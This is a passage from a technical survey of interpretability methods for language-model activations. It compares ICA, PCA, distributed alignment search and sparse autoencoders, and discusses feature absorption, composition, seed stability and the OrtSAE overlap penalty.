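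ICA's components are orthogonal in the whitened data, but undoing the whitening usually changes the angles between them. ICA can therefore recover independent features along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which aren't orthogonal. But it can't recover three features in a plane, because it never has more components than dimensions.

Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They thought earlier work, including the 2023 comparison, had underestimated the method because standard software often fails on language-model activations. Their version first scales every activation to the same length and accepts a result once most of the components have converged.

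In one test, called sparse probing, Liu and Han selected the few latents or components whose average activity best separated articles with a given property, such as being world news, from articles without it. They then trained a simple classifier on these alone. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on all three models and consistently beat PCA. In a second test, they removed the latents or components most closely linked to a topic and measured the effect on that topic and others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or moderate number were removed, but the SAEs caught up as the number grew.

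They also tried to label 150 randomly chosen independent components, 50 from each model, and succeeded with 142, including 127 with high confidence. Their procedure was stricter than the usual automated test, because annotators wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that shouldn't. For example, one component scored about 22 in magnitude on the word "after", but only about 1 once "when" replaced it. A second expert then checked the 127 confident labels and fully supported 121 and partly supported the rest. These results are good, but they don't show which method's features are easier to read, because nobody labelled SAE latents by the same procedure.

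Independent components and SAE latents also differ in how much text they cover. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one independent component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the SAE latents mostly peaked on a single word or short phrase. A component that spans a whole context may be easier to follow, but unlike an SAE, ICA gives every component a nonzero score on every token, so readers have to decide which small scores to ignore.

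SAEs can also describe an activation accurately with far fewer terms than PCA. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them using 64 coefficients each, apart from the first principal component. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained. PCA left 52% with the same 64 components for every token, and 43% with each token's 64 largest coefficients. In an orthonormal basis, keeping the largest coefficients is optimal, so PCA can't do better with 64 terms, though a different rotation might. A shorter description leaves less to read, but doesn't guarantee that each term is meaningful.

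Two papers also give some direct evidence that principal components are hard to read. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds no obvious interpretation for most of the SAE latents that align with the largest principal components. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the model's tenth principal component combined the quality and brightness of a signal, while an SAE had separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity. But simple classifiers trained on the full activations found information about the shape of events that no single latent captured.

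### Rotations learned with labels

Some orthogonal directions isolate a known piece of information much better than SAEs do. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds these directions by learning a rotation from examples of how the model should behave. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) uses DAS as an upper reference for four public SAEs.

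The experiment tested whether each method could separate a city's country from its continent. Suppose GPT-2 is processing a prompt about Toronto, and a researcher replaces part of the activation with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part contains only the country, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. DAS rotates both activations, swaps some coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation and the choice of coordinates until the model gives the intended answers. For the other methods, training only chooses which neurons or SAE latents to swap.

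The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the targeted fact and one for preserving the other. Changing nothing would score 50. DAS scored about 95 in the first seven layers, compared with about 70 for neurons. The best SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three did worse. In layer 1, when the target was the country, swapping neurons changed it 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46%.

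Part of the SAEs' shortfall may come from inaccurate reconstruction. In layer 1, simply replacing the activation with the best SAE's reconstruction left GPT-2 with 95% of its correct answers, but another SAE's reconstruction left it with only 56%. DAS also had an easier task, because it learned its directions from the same 40 cities that appeared in the test. Its success shows that directions separating the two facts exist, but a method without labels might not be able to find them.

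*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, extends this comparison to larger models and includes PCA. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer in Gemma-2, averaged over layers. Three tasks concern facts about cities. The other two concern multiple-choice questions, where the target is either the answer or its position in the list.

| What training could swap | Continent | Country | Language | Answer | Position |
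|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 88 | 76 |
| Individual coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 | 82 | 63 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 78 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 | 70 | 54 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 | 63 | 43 |

DAS, the individual coordinates and PCA all use orthogonal directions, yet their results differ widely. SAE latents did slightly better than principal components on the facts about cities, but much worse on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of rotation therefore seems to matter more here than whether the directions are orthogonal. Without using learned labels, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations into regions with their own local directions, and beats both PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 points on the facts about cities.

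DAS needs a separate rotation for each question, and the researcher has to know what to look for, so it doesn't produce a list of features to read. The subspace it finds can also be large. For the country in layer 1 of GPT-2, DAS selected 76% of the rotated coordinates, or about 580 of 768, though training didn't penalise selecting more than necessary. Rotating these coordinates among themselves wouldn't change the effect of the swap, so only the subspace they span has a particular meaning, not the individual directions.

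### Splitting activations into orthogonal subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for such subspaces without labels. They start from the idea that some features cannot occur together. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under", but not both. Such features can have overlapping directions without interfering, while features that often occur together need to be closer to orthogonal.

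They first tested this in a small network that had to represent 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time. After training, directions within each group overlapped, but the two groups occupied orthogonal subspaces. Orthogonality and superposition can therefore coexist in the same activation.

To find these subspaces in a language model, Huang and Hahn rotate the activations and divide the coordinates into blocks. If a block contains only one group of mutually exclusive features, its values cluster around a few lines, so most activations have a close neighbour in that block. If it mixes several groups, the values are more spread out. They therefore train the rotation to minimise the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within every block. When two blocks still share a lot of information, the method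 merges them. Treelets merge correlated variables in a similar way, but this method merges whole subspaces.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject, whose role in GPT-2 Small earlier research had already traced. They changed one subspace at a time and scored how concentrated the effect was. A score of 0 means that all subspaces had equal effects, and a score near 1 means that a single subspace accounted for nearly everything. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents, 0.38 for the better of two versions of PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation.

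The lead of Huang and Hahn's method over SAEs depends on how they calculated the average, which includes versions of the results adjusted for each subspace's size and variance. Without these adjustments, the averages are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68, and the SAE clusters do better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also reported the best of several settings for their method, and made the SAE clusters use the subspace sizes that their method had found.

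People can interpret each subspace by looking for passages with similar activations in it. For an occurrence of the word "a" in GPT-2, one subspace matched it with other passages containing "a", and another with passages where the previous word was "under". A third reflected its position in the text, and a fourth reflected the topic, which was licences and permission. These four subspaces usually played the same roles for other words. A reader can therefore ask the same few questions about every token, whereas an SAE activates a different set of latents each time.

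Orthogonal subspaces provide less detail than overcomplete features. The smallest subspaces started with 32 dimensions, so GPT-2's 768 dimensions could contain at most 24 of them. A subspace for the topic doesn't provide a separate direction for each topic, because rotating the coordinates within it doesn't change the distances between neighbours. Huang and Hahn also found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces and suggest that requiring strict orthogonality may be one reason.

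### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores depend on an SAE having learned the right directions. They trained normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the decoder directions could move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above. In the third, the encoder weights stayed at their random starting values.

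SAEs with directions held near random values had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The table shows the other results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
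| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted versions, and neither version matched the trained SAE on both tests. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs had a statistically significant lead in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing, though many of these leads were small.

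Sparse probing is easy to pass partly because the dictionaries are so large. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a given topic by chance. This makes dictionaries of different sizes harder to compare. ICA has at most 2,304 components for the same model, or 4,608 if positive and negative scores count separately, so matching an SAE on this test is more impressive for ICA than the scores alone suggest.

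The interpretability result is less surprising given that the score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. If the decoder directions are fixed, the encoder can still learn which passages should activate each latent. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore reflects something the SAE has learned, but it is little evidence of whether the decoder directions are correct.

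"Near random" directions also have more freedom to learn than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other target, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95 reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.31. This lowered the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the scores fell by less than the reachable similarity did.

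Trained directions did better than fully random ones at causal editing in layer 12, scoring 0.72 against 0.55. But in layer 19, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51. The score averages how well an edit changes the target and how well it preserves everything else, so making no edit would score about 0.5. The similar scores in layer 19 mean that neither version worked, so they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

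Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. In their synthetic experiment, SAEs could explain most of the variance without learning the true features, and the results on Gemma suggest that readable latents aren't much better evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. A person could correctly describe when a latent is active and still be wrong to treat its decoder direction as one of the model's own features.

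### How laboratories regard SAEs in late 2026

SAEs are still the standard tool for finding features in activations, but leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models with them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, which had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components. Anthropic also has a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports its use in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

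Goodfire, an interpretability company, has questioned whether SAEs are needed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for the unreadable neurons in a well-known vision model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

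If Cammarata is right, people may not need to train a separate dictionary, but that wouldn't make the features orthogonal. The neurons are orthogonal coordinates within their layer, but each one adds its own direction to the activation that the next layer receives. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as that activation has dimensions, so those directions form an overcomplete dictionary too.

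## What does redundancy do to features that people must read?

Redundancy helps a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describe each activation with fewer latents, but it can make the latents misleading. A latent with a clear label may stay at zero on text that fits the label because a more specific latent is active instead. Other latents represent combinations of features, and SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different sets of latents. Orthogonal directions avoid some of these problems, although principal components change more than SAE latents do when the training data change.

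### A saving that hides the parent feature

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as a direction p, and the detail that makes a token the word "short" as a direction c. Both have length one, and they are orthogonal. The activation for "snake" is p, and the activation for "short" is p + c, since "short" also starts with S. An SAE with two latents could learn p and c, or it could learn p and a mixture of the two:

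| Token | Using p and c | Using p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | p (L0 = 1, L1 = 1) | p (L0 = 1, L1 = 1) |
| "short" | p + c (L0 = 2, L1 = 2) | 1.41 × (p + c)/√2 (L0 = 1, L1 = 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, so training for sparsity favours the mixture. But the latent for p is then zero on "short", so someone who had labelled it "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "short" as starting with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general feature.

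A one-pass encoder can easily produce absorption. The parent latent computes max(⟨p, x⟩ − ⟨c, x⟩, 0), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". If the detail is half as strong, making the activation p + 0.5c, the parent latent falls to 0.5 instead of 0.

Absorption requires atoms that overlap, but not an overcomplete dictionary, since both dictionaries here have two atoms in a plane. Adding the missing atom doesn't prevent absorption. A dictionary of p, c and the mixture has the same geometry as the earlier a, b and u, so basis pursuit still describes p + c with the mixture alone. In any orthonormal basis that contains p, by contrast, the coefficient of p is 1 for both tokens.

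Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations made from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent for each. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, in a fifth of feature 0's cases. The latent for feature 0 became inactive in exactly the cases where both features occurred, and the latent for feature 1 now pointed in the direction of their sum. The SAE still learned the other two features perfectly.

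Too strong a sparsity penalty can also erase the detail instead of the parent. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case too, in which a parent such as "fruit" and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k children are active, each with a detail of length α in its own direction, and every active latent costs λ. Using a latent for each child costs kλ. Using one shared latent costs λ plus a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper whenever

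λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two children and α = 0.5, the details disappear once λ exceeds 0.5.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the first letter of each token, because they knew the correct answer for every token. They gave the model prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and trained a simple classifier for each letter on the model's activations. They then compared each classifier with the most similar latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs, and found that no SAE matched the classifiers.

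In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which was active on variants of "short", was active instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as latent 6510's on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

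Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. Chanin and colleagues then removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test. The effect almost vanished, which is good evidence that this component, rather than something else about "short", carried the spelling information.

For a wider count, they looked at tokens that the classifier got right but on which none of the letter's usual latents were active. They counted a token as absorption if one latent had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction. That threshold is barely above the typical cosine between random directions, so the count depends mainly on the measured effect. It probably misses many cases, because it excludes tokens where the usual latent is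 weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction.

Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. It also appeared in SAEs for two other models, with both L1 penalties and TopK. First-letter latents in very sparse SAEs missed many cases but gave few false alarms. Allowing more active latents reduced the misses but increased the false alarms.

First letters are easy to check but are a narrow test, and other features may be absorbed more or less often. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about uses in which a latent must catch every case, such as detecting deception. If a more specific latent absorbed one common kind of deception, a monitor that used only the general latent would miss it.

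### Combinations and splits

Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of independent features, which is called feature composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to represent the colours and shapes separately, but a blue square then needs two active latents. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination, so a blue square would need only one.

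Combination latents can suggest information that isn't in the activation. Suppose a text mentions a red square and a blue circle, and the model just adds the directions for red, blue, square and circle. The six separate latents represent these four features without pairing them. The nine combination latents can represent the same activation as "red square" plus "blue circle" or as "red circle" plus "blue square". Both descriptions are exact, with two active latents and an L1 sum of 2.83, so the pairing a reader sees is arbitrary.

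*Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by finding each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging the results. If the colour and shape directions are all orthogonal, the average is 0 for the six separate latents and 0.5 for the nine combinations. But real features may overlap too, so a high average isn't proof of composition.

Latents for common combinations of features can also displace latents for rare features. A forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, describes an SAE with three latents, trained on data with two common features and one rare one. The SAE may learn the two common features and their combination, and leave out the rare feature. With orthogonal features of strength 1 and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, a combination latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the common features occur together. Leaving out the rare feature raises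 the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. Learning the combination therefore gives a lower average loss if the common features occur together more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature occurs.

The post uses composition to explain feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for "the" in mathematical prose split into one for complex analysis and another for topology and abstract algebra. They thought the model itself might have many such finely divided features. The post suggests instead that the model has separate features for "the" and for each topic, and that larger SAEs have room for more of their combinations. Both accounts predict the same latent activity, so observing when the latents are active can't easily show which is right.

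Split latents can still be easy to read. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for those beginning with a lowercase l. Both have obvious labels, and together they cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent's label still looks right. But splitting can go too far. A commenter on the post noted that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent at a time, but readers would learn nothing about what different activations have in common.

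### Comparing and decomposing dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents each. If a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, inserting it usually improved the reconstruction, because it contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. Inserting a latent with a higher similarity usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then added the same information twice.

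The more similar latents could still replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the similarity threshold and swapped whole linked groups. On average, this improved the reconstruction and reduced the number of active latents. Some groups showed splitting, where one latent in the smaller SAE was linked to several in the larger one. In others, a latent in the larger SAE was similar to several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to separate "blue" and "square" latents.

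To look directly for the parts that make up a latent, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. For the Albert Einstein latent, the parts included science, famous people, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

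These results show that many latents have recognisable parts, but not that the parts are complete or more fundamental than the latents. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The wrong answers in the multiple-choice test were random latents, so a single relevant part could be enough to identify the right latent. Some parts also look accidental. The decomposition of the latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

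### Training the same SAE twice

Lee and colleagues valued orthonormal bases partly for their stability when an analyst adds or omits a variable. An SAE's latents can change even when it is retrained on the same data. PCA has no random starting weights, so it gives the same directions each time unless some variances are tied.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, with different random seeds. They matched latents across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

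Later studies found more agreement in smaller dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on a smaller Pythia model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured average similarity instead of counting matches.

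| Study | Model | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Matched in one other SAE | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Matched in one other SAE | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Matched in at least 95% of the other 95 | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Matched in both of two others | 64% |
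| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine similarity of paired latents | 0.80 |

The measures and training settings differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size. But Paulo and Belrose varied only the size and also found that larger dictionaries agreed less.

Many unmatched latents were readable. In Paulo and Belrose's automated tests, latents that appeared in more SAEs had higher label scores on average, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have found the citation feature.

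Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents that nearly always reappeared with those that almost never did. The stable latents were 4.5 times as likely to have perfect label scores, and their labels more often described phrases or meanings. Among the unstable latents, 39% of labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% among the stable ones. Because the unstable latents were rarely active, the researchers removed four times as many of them, but this still damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Instability therefore mainly affects the less important latents, at least when importance means the average effect on predictions.

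Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The latents could still have high label scores, but few reappeared across seeds. Checking whether latents reappear therefore provides useful evidence that label scores alone don't.

### A growing set of stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger SAEs should be more reliable guides to a model's features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, whose directions are distinct enough for sparse recovery. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, no other dictionary meeting the same conditions can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K atoms. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K atoms for some activations.

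This seems to rule out composition, but only because of the assumption about strengths. A single "blue square" latent works if blue and square always have the same relative strength, but no single direction can reproduce all the combinations if their strengths vary independently. The theorem also requires every set of K features to occur together without any others. This excludes hierarchies, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for parent and child features.

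Their main theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to hold all the features. Let pᵢ be the fraction of texts in which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all features outside the m most common. A well-trained SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the SAE recovers more of the common features while keeping those it already had. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i², making the dictionary a hundred times larger only multiplies the number of guaranteed features by about ten. SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

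Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. This is strong evidence of a persistent core. But these roughly 2,900 directions make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less. How often latents are active may explain both findings. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that the most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 across seeds, compared with 0.51 for the rarest.

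The theory also predicts that a parent feature can disappear as an SAE grows and then return. For example, the researchers tracked how often the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on words with four longer prefixes:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

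In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included part of the direction for "a". The largest SAE had both the general latent and specific ones. It also had 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 in the two smaller SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs also had 128, so the strict limit on active latents probably contributed more to it than the size of the dictionary did.

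The prefix results show that SAEs lack the kind of stability Lee and colleagues described, because adding latents changed which inputs activated an existing one. But an orthonormal basis can also change when the data change. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text and compared the directions from each pair of collections. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and typically 1%, for principal components.

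PCA probably did worse because small changes in the data can rotate components that have similar variances. The rotated components may still span much the same space, so they are harder to interpret individually but not necessarily less useful together. Still, the comparison shows that orthogonality doesn't guarantee stable features.

Leask and colleagues describe latents from a large SAE as combinations of latents like those in a small one, while Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing latents from small SAEs as mixtures of latents from their largest. For example, one latent from a small SAE mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which had its own latent in the larger SAE. Writing one set of directions in terms of another doesn't show which set is more basic. The persistence of Peng and colleagues' features is better evidence, but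 they haven't tested the theory on the activations inside a language model that generates text.

### Why latents change between runs

Having more latents than dimensions doesn't necessarily cause instability. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs with 16 latents recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and agreed with one another about as well. Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that enough varied examples determine such a dictionary uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. The theorem requires about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ examples for 16,384 latents with only two active. Training seems to need far fewer, since the experiment succeeded with 50,000 examples when the theorem required about 940,000.

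Spare latents reduce agreement between SAEs. In another experiment, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 features. The best match for each feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two SAEs was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, so SAEs trained with different seeds learned different but valid ones. Disagreement between SAEs therefore doesn't prove that they have missed the features.

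Too many active latents can also make the description ambiguous. Any 513 vectors in 512 dimensions are linearly dependent, so some activations have two different descriptions with at most 257 atoms each. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on 512-dimensional activations and found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The last setting is close to the 257 atoms at which descriptions can no longer all be unique, although most of its latents were also rarely active.

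Overlap between directions doesn't seem to be enough to make a latent unstable. Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours varied less between seeds, the opposite of what they expected. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had closer neighbours about 82% of the time. Matched latents were usually active on the same tokens, so the matches weren't just due to chance in a crowded region. Stable latents may have closer neighbours because every run learns several related latents for important concepts.

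Instability can be worse when many features share very few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data in 32 dimensions with 20 of the 100 features confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered those 20 directions only about a quarter of the time but nearly always recovered the other 80. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different seeds also spanned similar subspaces. Different SAEs may therefore find the same region where some features lie but divide it differently.

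Training also causes variation, because an SAE's loss is non-convex and different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to this. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that there are many points where changing the encoder or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss, even though a better solution exists. At these points, latents respond to several unrelated features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, longer training helped until the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

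Non-convexity can't be the only cause of instability, because SAEs that share it vary widely in stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with about 60 active latents and found that 0.3% of latents were unstable with an L1 penalty, compared with 10% for TopK, though the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable, but Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, partly because their L1 SAE had many rarely active latents. It isn't clear which result would hold under the same training settings.

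Finally, some features may have no single correct scale. A larger dictionary can divide "mathematics" into algebra and topology, then divide those again, and each level may be useful. Hierarchies also leave some freedom in the directions. If zₚ and z_c are the strengths of a parent p and a detail c, then for any number t

zₚp + z_c c = (zₚ + t z_c)p + z_c(c − tp)

When t is −1 and both strengths are 1, the parent's coefficient is zero and the second direction is p + c, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child can be much stronger than the parent, because a negative t would then sometimes make the parent's coefficient negative. Positive t remains possible, so their theorem for hierarchies guarantees that latents are active on the right texts, but not that each child has a unique direction.

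Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and choosing one that suits the task. Someone looking for any mention of San Francisco might prefer a small dictionary, while someone looking for Alcatraz would need a larger one. If Peng and colleagues are right, a large enough SAE with enough active latents could serve both.

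## Does penalising overlap between features make them easier to read?

Penalising overlap between a sparse autoencoder's directions reduces feature absorption and may make features easier to edit separately, but it hasn't raised interpretability scores. The penalty pushes the directions towards right angles, as in an orthogonal basis, while the dictionary stays overcomplete. The usual interpretability test is barely sensitive to absorption, so the unchanged scores don't settle whether the features become easier to read.

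### How OrtSAE penalises overlap

Absorption and composition both produce latents with similar directions. In the earlier example, the latent for "starts with S" had direction p, and the latent for "short" that absorbed it had direction (p + c)/√2, so their cosine similarity was 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues designed OrtSAE to make such pairs costly. At each training step it does the following:

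1. Divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192.
2. For each decoder direction, find the largest cosine similarity with any other direction in the same chunk.
3. Square these values, average them over all the latents, multiply the average by a weight of 0.25, and add the result to the loss.

Comparing every pair among 65,536 directions would take over two billion comparisons per step, and doubling the dictionary would quadruple that number. With chunks of a fixed size, each direction is compared with only 8,191 others, so doubling the dictionary doubles the work. Any two directions share a chunk about once every eight steps, so the penalty reaches every similar pair. Applying the penalty at every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well as applying it at every step, and made training 11% slower than with no penalty.

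The penalty uses the largest signed cosine, so it ignores pairs of directions that are nearly opposite. A dictionary with such pairs can have a low penalty and still have a coherence near 1.

A small calculation shows why a penalty like this reduces absorption without removing it. Suppose a parent feature p and a detail c occur together in a fraction q of activations, each at strength 1, and the SAE has an L1 penalty with weight λ. Tilting the detail's latent towards p until their cosine is s lowers the parent's coefficient by about s, which saves about λqs. If the overlap costs gs², the total is lowest near

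s = λq/(2g)

With λq = 0.02 and g = 0.1, the cosine settles at 0.1, and the parent's coefficient on "short" is about 0.9 instead of zero. For a pair that occurs together a tenth as often, the cosine settles at 0.01, so the same penalty separates rare pairs more strongly than common ones. These figures are only an illustration, because OrtSAE limits the number of active latents with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty.

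### Less absorption, but the same interpretability score

Korznikov and colleagues trained OrtSAE, with 65,536 latents, on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. With 70 latents active on average, absorption was 65% lower than in a BatchTopK SAE and composition was 15% lower. The average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower. Explained variance was slightly lower, but Gemma's loss when predicting text was 2.53 with either SAE's reconstructions, compared with 2.45 with the original activations.

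The pattern was similar at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama 3 8B:

| | Gemma, BatchTopK | Gemma, OrtSAE | Llama, BatchTopK | Llama, OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.769 | 0.762 |
| Average cosine with nearest direction | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.327 | 0.107 |
| Composition | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.461 | 0.316 |
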